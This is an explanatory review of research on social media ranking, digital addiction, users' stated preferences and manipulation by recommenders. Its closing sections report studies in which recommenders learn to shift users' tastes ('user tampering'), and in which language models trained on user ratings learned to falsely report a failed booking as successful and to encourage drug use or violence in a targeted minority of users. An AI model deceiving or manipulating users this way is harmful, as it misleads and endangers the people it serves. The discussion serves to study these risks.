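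Other reasons for caution are that fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, those who did knew they were in one, and each left the platform while their friends stayed. Still, this evidence is much better than most in the field. One meta-analysis of social media and well-being drew on 226 correlational studies, and when Allcott and colleagues applied standard correlational methods to their own data, the estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

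### Whether the ranking is to blame

Quitting a platform removes friends' posts, strangers' posts, like counts and ranking at once, so these experiments can't show which of them causes the harm. Facebook's early history suggests that a social network can do some harm without ranking. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that the site worsened college students' mental health as it spread in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed.

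Few studies change only the ranking of a feed. The 2023 experiment on X did, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on subjective well-being. Well-being was 0.033 standard deviations lower among people who switched the algorithm on (p = 0.34) and 0.010 lower among those who switched it off (p = 0.63).

The null result for switching X's ranking off is more informative than the one for switching it on. The p-values imply a 95% interval for switching it on that runs from a loss of about 0.10 to a gain of about 0.04, so the harm could be larger than the benefit of quitting Facebook. The interval for switching it off is narrower, from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.03. Switching it off therefore probably did less for well-being than quitting Facebook did. However, some participants ignored their assigned tab, and the X study measured life satisfaction, while the Facebook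 study measured recent feelings.

The ranking did keep people on X. Those who switched it on scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on an index of engagement (interval 0.03 to 0.25), and they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back their use. These figures don't measure whether people wanted to spend the extra time there.

### Using more than one wants

In economics, addiction combines habit formation, where using something today leads a person to use more of it later, with a self-control problem, where someone plans to cut down and fails to when the time comes. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 test for both. About 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook advertisements, installed an Android app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

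One experiment tested for habit by paying a randomly chosen group of people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of a set of apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To test for self-control problems, researchers gave some participants a tool for limiting their own daily use, with limits taking effect the following day. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they were already spending only as much time on apps like Instagram as they wanted.

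Using both results in an economic model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This estimate is less certain than the 22-minute figure, which they measured directly. For individual participants, the estimate ranges widely, with 22% under 10 minutes a day and 13% over 100. In the survey before the experiment, about 42% did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones.

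The paid group's overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. Effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not significant. The researchers estimated that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. People can spend more time on a platform than they think they should and still be better off having it.

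The participants were volunteers who set their limits with guidance from the survey, whereas few people use the similar tools already on their phones. The study also predates the rise of short video. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults increased the estimated effect of self-control problems.

This experiment didn't vary the ranking either, so it can't show how many of the 48 minutes are due to the recommender rather than to notifications or boredom. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggest a useful way to separate addictive features from merely engaging ones by asking whether users would keep the feature if they had to choose in advance. An engagement-driven feed cannot distinguish the two because both increase viewing time.

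### Teenagers

Most of the public worry concerns teenagers, but neither experiment included anyone under 18. The closest group in the deactivation study was women aged 18 to 24, whose emotional state improved by 0.111 standard deviations when they left Instagram (p = 0.002). No other group of Instagram users showed a significant effect. This fits the common fear about Instagram and young women, but the comparison was not planned in advance, and the test for a difference between the age and sex groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). Leaving Facebook, by contrast, benefited people over 35 more than younger people.

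Between 2008 and 2022, a standard measure of psychological distress worsened by 0.37 standard deviations among Americans aged 18 to 24. The effect of leaving Instagram on that age group is about 17% as large. Allcott and colleagues warn against concluding that Instagram caused 17% of the rise in distress, because one person leaving the app for five weeks differs from a whole generation adopting it over 15 years.

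School phone restrictions provide some evidence on minors. At least 37 American states had restricted phones in schools by May 2026, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cite several recent studies in which such restrictions improved pupils' well-being, academic results or both. These studies are quasi-experimental, which means they use differences in policy instead of assigning schools at random. A phone ban also takes away games and messages, so the studies don't isolate the effect of feeds. Teenagers may well have weaker self-control than the adults in the 2020 experiment, as its authors suspect, but they may also get more from social media, and the experiment can't settle either point.

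### What courts and regulators have decided

Several cases about "addictive design" reached a decision or a settlement in 2026. They carry very different weight as evidence.

| Case | Stage reached | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| *K.G.M. v. Meta*, Los Angeles | Jury verdict in March; appeal by July | A finding of negligence towards one plaintiff |
| States against Meta, Oakland | Settlement in August, during the trial | Allegations that no jury ruled on |
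| EU: TikTok's design | February | Preliminary finding |
| EU: Instagram's and Facebook's design | July | Preliminary finding |
| EU: TikTok's recommender | November | Preliminary finding |

In the Los Angeles case, the first of thousands of similar suits to reach trial, the jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported the companies' appeal in July. The verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the experiments, because a product can badly harm a few people while barely affecting most.

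The states accused Meta of deliberately building features that addict children and hiding this from the public. When the trial opened, their lawyer said the company had concealed what it knew about harm to mental health, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class (Law360, *'Profits Won'*). About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. The terms for children include a hard cap on daily use, pauses, no push notifications during school hours and limits on "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). These terms may reduce the time children spend in the feed, but they don't require Meta to stop ranking it by predicted engagement.

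The European Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok has breached the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It says TikTok did not adequately assess the dangers of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It also thinks TikTok disregarded warning signs, such as how long minors use the app at night, and that users can dismiss the app's time-management tools too easily.

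The Commission made much the same case against Meta in July, and it wants Instagram and Facebook to make their recommenders "less engagement-oriented" (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)). In November it addressed TikTok's ranking itself. The more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed shows, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

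None of these EU findings is final. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) raises the question of whether the findings against Meta were lawful. Even a confirmed breach would mainly show that a company failed to assess or reduce a risk, which is easier to prove than a claim that its ranking made people ill.

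The Commission also drew on internal company data and documents. These can show what a company knew or feared, which matters for negligence. But an internal survey has the same weaknesses as any other survey when used as evidence of cause and effect.

### From scrolling to talking

A digest of 15 items ends, so it lacks the infinite scroll and autoplay that regulators object to. The policy researcher could also write a limit into her statement, such as one digest a day. She would be setting the limit in advance, as the participants with the time-limit tool did, and the agent could make her wait a few minutes before overriding it. But if she can talk to her recommender, the conversation may hold her attention in a way that a list of papers would not.

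The best-known controlled evidence on how chatbot use affects well-being comes from a trial by OpenAI and MIT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers compared a text chatbot with two voice chatbots, one that spoke engagingly and one that spoke neutrally. They also compared personal conversations with non-personal and open-ended ones. Their questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

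*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports in its summary that participants who spent longer talking to the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and showed more dependence and problematic use. These associations were small, and they don't show that longer use caused the problems, because the trial randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation but let participants choose how long to talk. Lonely people may talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so any overall change in loneliness during it might have happened anyway.

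Correlations proved a poor guide in research on social media, so they may also be a poor guide to the effects of chatbots. To measure what heavy chatbot use does, researchers would have to vary how much people use chatbots, as the deactivation experiments did with social media. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes one study that came closer to this. It encouraged 89 people to use a chatbot socially and emotionally for at least ten minutes a day, while another 60 used the internet and AI as they normally would. With groups that small, the study could easily miss effects the size of those in the Facebook experiment.

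Participants in that study said they became attached to the chatbot partly because it seemed understanding and did not judge them. An agent that asks a user why she has been seeing less of her sister, to choose better posts for her, gives her much more occasion to feel understood in this way than one that fetches papers on auditing.

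## What users choose, what they say, and what they would want on reflection

People who pay for tools that limit their own scrolling want something that their scrolling doesn't show. Lazar and colleagues claim that a language model could serve such wishes because users can state them directly, much as they would instruct a new human assistant. For this to work, behaviour has to be a poor guide to people's considered preferences, and what they write has to be a better one. The evidence is stronger for the first point than for the second.

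### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can still make them worse off. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

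Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user consumes one item after another. With probability *p*, an item tempts the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. For every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

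A visit therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items. This gives:

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self foresees all this and stays away if its welfare would be negative. Here are some invented cases with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1:

| Feed | *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
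|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Longest session | 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more tempting still | 0.85 | – | – | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| Starting point, but interesting for longer | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

As the platform makes its content more tempting, sessions grow from 10 items to 14 and welfare falls from 5 to 1. If the platform instead makes the content interesting for longer, sessions also grow to 14 items, but welfare rises to 7. The platform can't tell these cases apart from session length alone. If it maximises session length, it will stop at 15 items, where the user gains nothing from visiting, and if it goes any further she will quit. Kleinberg and colleagues see this pattern in heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

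In the model, some temptation can make users better off. If more tempting items are also more enjoyable, so that *v* rises by 0.4 × *p*, welfare climbs from 5 to 6 at *p* = 0.5. It then falls to zero at about *p* = 0.9, where a session lasts nearly 19 items. A recommender that removed everything people find hard to resist would also make this user worse off.

The problem affects anyone who can observe only users' behaviour, including a well-meaning outsider whose browser plugin reorders a feed according to what the user does. An agent recommender that learned from what its user opened would have the same problem, even if it were designed to serve that user's interests. The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but finding out how often they do requires empirical research.

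### What Twitter users said about their feeds

If a feed is full of angry posts, its user may have chosen to follow angry people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two feeds for each participant to separate that choice from the effect of ranking. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and hid them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

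The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Author is hostile to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader feels better about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader feels better about their own side | +0.08 |
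| Reader wants tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

The researchers had preregistered a hypothesis that the ranked feed would leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test rankings partly on whether users come back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but did not want the political tweets the ranking chose for them, so the mismatch between engagement and stated preference was specific to politics.

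Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement-based feed. But the improvement came mainly from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat would see fewer insults to Democrats but about as many to Republicans. The new selection also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

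There were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so few may have been civil posts from opponents. The researchers also made a small change to the method: when a reader wanted two tweets equally, they favoured the one without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side or overruling anything a reader had said.

An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for political groups, and suggest people may favour their own political side deliberately. If so, a recommender that perfectly followed users' considered preferences would still show many of them political content they agree with. Anyone who objects to that has to argue from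 what is good for society, since the users would be getting what they want.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They also answered immediately after reading each tweet, so the study measured their stated preferences rather than what they would want on reflection.

### X's feed and its users' values

People's general values may be closer to their considered preferences than their verdict on a single tweet is. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users with what X shows them. X's former head of product was responding to this study when he made his remarks on ragebait. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, the researchers surveyed users on 19 basic values from a standard psychological scale, ranging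 from humility to hedonism. They then scored posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds on the same scale.

People on X followed accounts that matched their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that clashed with those values. In an article republished by Stuff, researchers report that the algorithm was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. It was most likely to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable or protecting nature. Users often liked posts that fitted their values but often replied to posts that didn't, and the researchers conclude that the algorithm learned more from the replies.

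The promoted content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. Stuff attributes this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to, but Epstein told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content. The earlier experiment on X supports a related explanation, because it found that X's ranked feed favoured conservative posts. If X promoted such posts for any reason, Democrats would see more posts that clashed with their values and have more to argue with. The study doesn't show whether the promotion or the arguing came first.

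In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in which users set a slider for each of the 19 values. A language model labels the posts, and the system reorders the feed to match the sliders. The new order was almost unrelated to the old one, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found that participants' existing feeds gave priority to individualistic values.

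People recognised the feed that matched their settings 72.6% of the time when they had chosen one value and 61.5% when they had chosen several. Both figures are better than chance, so a language model can apply a stated value well enough for people to notice. The drop matters because most people care about several things at once. Epstein also worries about "value echo chambers", in which people see only content that agrees with their values.

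### How well stated interests predict choices

The written profiles Ramos and colleagues tested did well, but evidence from a working news app is less encouraging. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared the interests 698 users had selected with the articles they opened over six months.

For 77% of users, the category they opened most was among their stated interests. When Park compared each user's reading with someone else's stated interests, the figure was still 62%. Most people read the popular categories, so another user's list will often include their favourite. A stricter measure compared each user's stated interests with their three most-opened categories, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). The average was 0.23, against 0.16 for swapped lists.

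These profiles were lists of categories, and a written paragraph could include much more detail. Clicks are also an imperfect standard for judging them, since 65% came from headline sections of the app, where people may open whatever is prominent. Even a perfect record of someone's considered preferences would predict their clicks poorly if they often opened articles they later regretted reading. A low score against clicks may therefore mean that the profile is inaccurate or that the clicks don't reflect what the person would want on reflection.

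Preferences also change with the setting. *Rushes* (2026) introduces a dataset of people's choices in branching story games. Predictions were right 38.9% of the time when they drew on a user's earlier choices in the same game, but only 29.1% when they drew on other games. Someone who likes action in a science-fiction story may not want it in a mystery. Choices in games are only a rough guide to feeds, but a statement of preferences written with the morning's work in mind may not suit a Sunday evening. Language models have also not yet been shown to keep a stable picture of one person's preferences over time, as Lazar and colleagues acknowledge.

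### Putting wishes into words

People often leave out things that matter to them when they describe what they want to see. One participant in Popowski, Wu and colleagues' *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) asked for very funny videos with good editing, then preferred the feed that had more political satire. The researchers call this the "articulation gap" and tested whether an interview could close it.

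Researchers asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. Each person then produced a second description. Some were interviewed by a language model about the feed's purpose, topics and tone, while others worked alone from written instructions that covered similar points. A system built a feed from each description using real Bluesky posts, and participants compared their two feeds.

| How people produced the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
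|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Participants liked 56% of the posts in the feeds based on their interviews, compared with 50% in the feeds based on their first descriptions. Written instructions brought no significant improvement, so a settings page with better prompts probably won't produce the same gain. Even after the interview, about half of the interviewed participants were no happier with their feeds. Some found their feeds repetitive. One who had asked for *Star Wars* posts got fewer of them after the interview, apparently because the extra requirements diluted the main one.

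Interviewed participants also rated the feed based on their own first description lower than the other group rated theirs. The questions may have helped them discover what they wanted or given them new standards. Popowski and colleagues can't tell which, and the difference matters because a recommender could change people's preferences while appearing to learn them.

Some wishes concern the feed as a whole. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. They also considered the balance of perspectives across the feed and weighed trustworthiness against relevance. Users can't express such wishes by listing topics or rating individual posts, but a language-model recommender can compare a written request for balance with its record of what it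 has shown.

### How many people use the controls

A recommender can follow a user's stated preferences only if the user writes them down. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Users often make little use of controls over ranking, but when they do use them, their choices agree well with surveys and measures of quality.

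Ofcom's *Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective* reports that 26% of social media users in the UK said they had used content controls at least once. Of these, 38% said the controls had improved their experience, and almost half noticed no change. Children use safety tools even less. *Measuring Risk* (2026), from the Georgetown University research institute KGI, draws on internal Meta and TikTok data that emerged in American lawsuits. It reports that often fewer than 2% of minors used tools such as break reminders, screen-time management and parental controls.

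These figures don't prove that people are indifferent. KGI notes that the companies' own documents suggest the tools' design may have made them less effective, and most people in the time-limit experiment used the tool when a survey guided them through the choice. But unless a recommender prompts people similarly, most will probably write nothing, and it will have to infer what they want from their behaviour or give everyone the same default.

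### "No bad news"

Suppose a man has been reading about disasters every night and sleeping badly, so he tells his recommender to show him no bad news. If the authorities warn a month later that his street may flood by morning, a recommender that follows his words exactly will withhold the warning.

This version of the case is fairly easy because he forgot an exception that he would have added at once if asked, and a capable model could infer this. A report that his employer may close, or a post in which a friend says she has cancer, is harder to handle. He might want to know, or he might have written the instruction to avoid exactly this kind of news.

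Considered preferences depend on good information, which he can't have about a post he hasn't seen. The recommender has read the post, so it has to guess what he would choose if he had read it. If it shows him the post, it overrides what he said because of a wish he never expressed. If it withholds the post, he may miss it when he most needs it. Treating some wishes as nearly absolute and others as more flexible would not help, because the man wrote only three words and did not say which kind he meant.

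A user can more easily correct a recommender that shows him something upsetting than one that hides something he needed. He can complain about what he sees, but he may never find out what was hidden, so he has no reason to change the instruction.

One reply is to combine his statement with other signals. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, such as whether a post was worth the reader's time, and several platforms train models to predict the answers of people they haven't asked. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation. They may improve a feed on average even though they are a weak guide to how one person would rate one post.

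Long-term behaviour may be more informative than clicks. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. This fits the two-selves model, in which the reflective self decides whether to visit at all. But people also return out of habit, and long-term averages can't help with a warning that matters to one street for one night. The man's recent behaviour would mislead the recommender, because his nightly reading about disasters would look like a taste for them.

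Another reply is to ask users again later about their preferences. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Compass* that people often don't have a settled preference to state and work out what they want as they use a feed. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts lets people name things they want to see more of or avoid. It prompts them about videos it can't clearly match to those choices, and it suggests new preferences when a user's behaviour hints at one, for instance when someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one.

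In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those whom the extension prompted refined their preferences 11.5 times on average. Those who had to do so unprompted averaged 0.14 times, and some forgot that the system existed. Videos that people wanted made up 49.3% of the prompted group's feeds and 20.3% of the other group's, and both groups found the system about equally easy to use. However, Barua and colleagues attribute the better feeds largely to another feature, which automatically simulated viewing to steer YouTube's algorithm. The trial is therefore good evidence that prompts get people to refine their preferences, but much weaker evidence that these refinements improved their feeds.

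A single question about safety warnings would solve the problem for the man by the river. Asking whether he wants to hear bad news about friends is harder, because a question that comes just after his friend's post gives the news away. The recommender would have to ask such questions in advance, and no interview can anticipate everything. If it asks at midnight, when he is already scrolling, he may also answer on impulse instead of saying what he would want on reflection.

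Editable profiles are a third reply, but they work only if he can see what his instructions do. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a system for designing Bluesky feeds, in which ten people compared three versions with increasingly rich controls. The richer versions did not necessarily feel like more work, and it mattered more whether people could check and repair the results. A recommender could therefore keep a list of withheld items, under plain headings such as "local safety" and "friends' health", that the man could open when he felt ready.

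After seeing that list, he might change his instruction to "No bad news unless I need to act on it." This would let the flood warning through, but the recommender would have to judge what he needs to act on. If its operator earned money from the time he spent reading, the operator would have a reason to classify a lot of news as urgent.

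## Manipulation by the recommender itself

Suppose the operator labels ordinary news as urgent because the man by the river then reads for longer. The recommender has interpreted his instruction correctly, but it is using his fear of missing a warning to keep him reading. Most people would call that manipulation. They would disagree about many other cases, so it helps to define manipulation before asking which designs avoid it.

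### What counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds that earlier definitions of manipulation draw on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if changing their behaviour, beliefs or preferences would raise its reward in training, though it may never learn to act on that incentive. A language model can also manipulate people without such an incentive, by imitating manipulative passages in the novels and web pages it learned from. Even so, Carroll and colleagues expect much of the manipulation in practice to come from training incentives, which designers can change.

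Manipulation differs from accidental influence in being intended, but a machine doesn't need a mind to have intent in this sense. On one account, a system intends an influence if we can understand it as planning how that influence will serve its objective. A recommender that tries out an item at random and happens to frighten someone into reading all night has made an error rather than manipulated them. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in a language model, so *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead at the intentions of the designer or user, the product's purpose, or its foreseeable effects. If a company's own tests showed that a ranking kept people up all night and the company released it anyway, that effect would be hard to call an accident.

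Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) raises the case of guilt trips. If an agent tells the policy researcher that her sister will be hurt if she skips another post, she can see exactly what it is doing and still give in. This isn't coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one. So covertness makes manipulation easier but isn't necessary for it.

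Harm is the most disputed criterion. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to opt out, and many would call the result good. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates two harms that are easily confused in such cases, process harm, which is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, and outcome harm, which is a bad decision. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so it would miss many cases in which the process is bad but the outcome is only slightly worse.

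A workable definition of manipulation is influence that changes what people believe, want or do by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. Rational persuasion instead offers reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any, and it is manipulative to the extent that it works only because people don't stop to think. Deception is manipulation through false beliefs, but people can also manipulate with true statements, for example by talking about recent crashes to keep a friend from boarding a plane.

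### Diverse news, requested and unrequested

The policy researcher asked for at least one item a week that argues against her own views. Her recommender does not manipulate her by supplying it, even if her opinions change and the recommender planned for that, because she knows why the item is there and can read it and disagree. But her request does not cover every means of achieving its aim, so a recommender that introduced the item with a guilt trip would still be manipulating her.

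Suppose another user made no such request, and his recommender adds opposing articles to broaden his outlook. He doesn't know why they appear, so this would probably count as manipulation under a definition based on covertness. Under the process definition it is a nudge, because he can see what each article is and who published it, and he can judge it or skip it. He may reasonably object that nobody asked him, but that is a complaint about who directs his attention. The nudge becomes manipulation if the recommender hides the source or falsely tells him that all his friends have read the article.

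This second case has a complication, because a recommender could show him exactly the same articles for a much worse reason.

### How changing the user can pay

In a made-up example, a recommender shows a user ten items a week for two weeks and receives one point for each item she opens. In the first week, she would open five of ten varied news items or four of ten partisan ones. A week of varied news would not change her tastes, but a week of partisan items would, and in the second week she would then open eight of ten partisan items but only three of ten varied ones.

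| Week 1 | Week 2 | Items opened | Items she would have opened with her original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Varied | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 |
| Varied | Partisan | 5 + 4 = 9 | 9 |
| Partisan | Varied | 4 + 3 = 7 | 9 |
| Partisan | Partisan | 4 + 8 = 12 | 8 |

A system that maximises each week's points separately starts with varied news, because that earns five points rather than four, and stays with it. A system that maximises the total chooses partisan news, giving up a point in the first week to gain three in the second. The two weeks don't have to count equally. If a point next week is worth γ points now, the partisan plan scores higher when 4 + 8γ is greater than 5 + 5γ, that is, when γ is above one third.

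The system can learn this strategy without anyone programming it. During training, it tries different sequences of items, and the training procedure makes high-scoring sequences more likely. The system can arrive at the partisan plan this way without any concept of taste or politics.

The two-selves model assumes that the user's real preferences stay fixed while the feed tempts her away from them. Here the recommender changes the preferences themselves, and she may then sincerely say that she likes her feed. That doesn't prove she is worse off, since a good music teacher also changes people's tastes.

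In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure such changes in users' preferences without deciding which are good. They scored a recommender's choices by users' current preferences, by their original ones, and by those they would have developed if they had seen random items. In a simulation, they trained some recommenders to raise all three scores, which penalises changing users' preferences.

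| Simulated recommender | Engagement | Score by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by about 30%. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, which matters because a company can't observe preferences directly. But they had built the simulation so that users with certain preferences were more predictable, which meant the recommender could increase engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The penalty also discourages changes that a user would welcome. The short-sighted system shifted preferences too, though less, so rewarding only immediate engagement is not a complete remedy.

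*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formally defines the problem. A recommender engages in "user tampering" if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't affect users' preferences. The two-week recommender meets this definition because it would have shown the user varied news if partisan items had no effect on her tastes.

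In the researchers' own simulation, each user received 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on left-wing posts 40% of the time and on the others 10%. The researchers assumed that posts from the opposing side would make users more loyal to their own. With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, but which made them more likely to click on left-wing posts later. It treated all five simulated users this way except the centrist.

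That result depends heavily on the assumption about opposing posts. In the Facebook experiment that reduced like-minded content, people saw more from the other side and did not become more polarised, so a real recommender might gain nothing from this strategy. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. The lasting change in whom people followed on X shows that a feed can change its users, but not that the ranker selected posts for that purpose.

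The simulation explains why unrequested diverse news complicates matters. Halfway through the session, a left-wing user's screen would look as if the recommender were broadening his outlook. To tell manipulation from a real attempt to do that, an auditor has to ask why the system chose those posts, and the test Kasirzadeh and Evans propose helps with that. The test can't identify manipulation by itself, because a maths tutoring program also chooses exercises for their effect on the student. But the student signed up for that effect and can judge whether it is happening.

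Kasirzadeh and Evans explain why most proposed fixes for systems that tamper with their own reward don't work for recommenders. These fixes require that a user's hidden preferences have no effect on what the system observes, but a recommender learns by observing how people respond. One fix that could work in principle is to reward the system according to a fixed model of the user's tastes instead of her actual clicks, so that changing her tastes wouldn't increase its reward. However, if she became interested in politics on her own, the recommender would keep serving her old interests.

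### What language adds

A written statement of the user's wishes could avoid that last difficulty. If the system's reward depends on how well items fit the statement, changing the user's tastes does not increase the reward, and she can edit the statement when her interests change. But a language model can also talk to her, and it might persuade her to make the statement easier to satisfy.

Besides arguing for an item, the model can frame it and flatter the reader. In the policy researcher's digest, it could introduce the same paper as "a careful test of the point you made last month" or "a small study with an unusual sample". Both descriptions might be true, and she may decide whether to open the paper based on the one she sees.

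Whether a model learns to exploit this depends on how its developer trains it. Operators have commercial reasons to reward whatever keeps people coming back, and an obvious signal to use is the thumbs-up users give to replies they like.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, which the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or become violent. The model had already been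 through ordinary safety training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

The most worrying result came when the researchers varied how many of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Harmful encouragement lowers the ratings from most users and raises them from a few, so a model gets the highest ratings by telling the two groups apart. The result held even when the background details did not mention gullibility. A personal recommender would have much more information for identifying such users.

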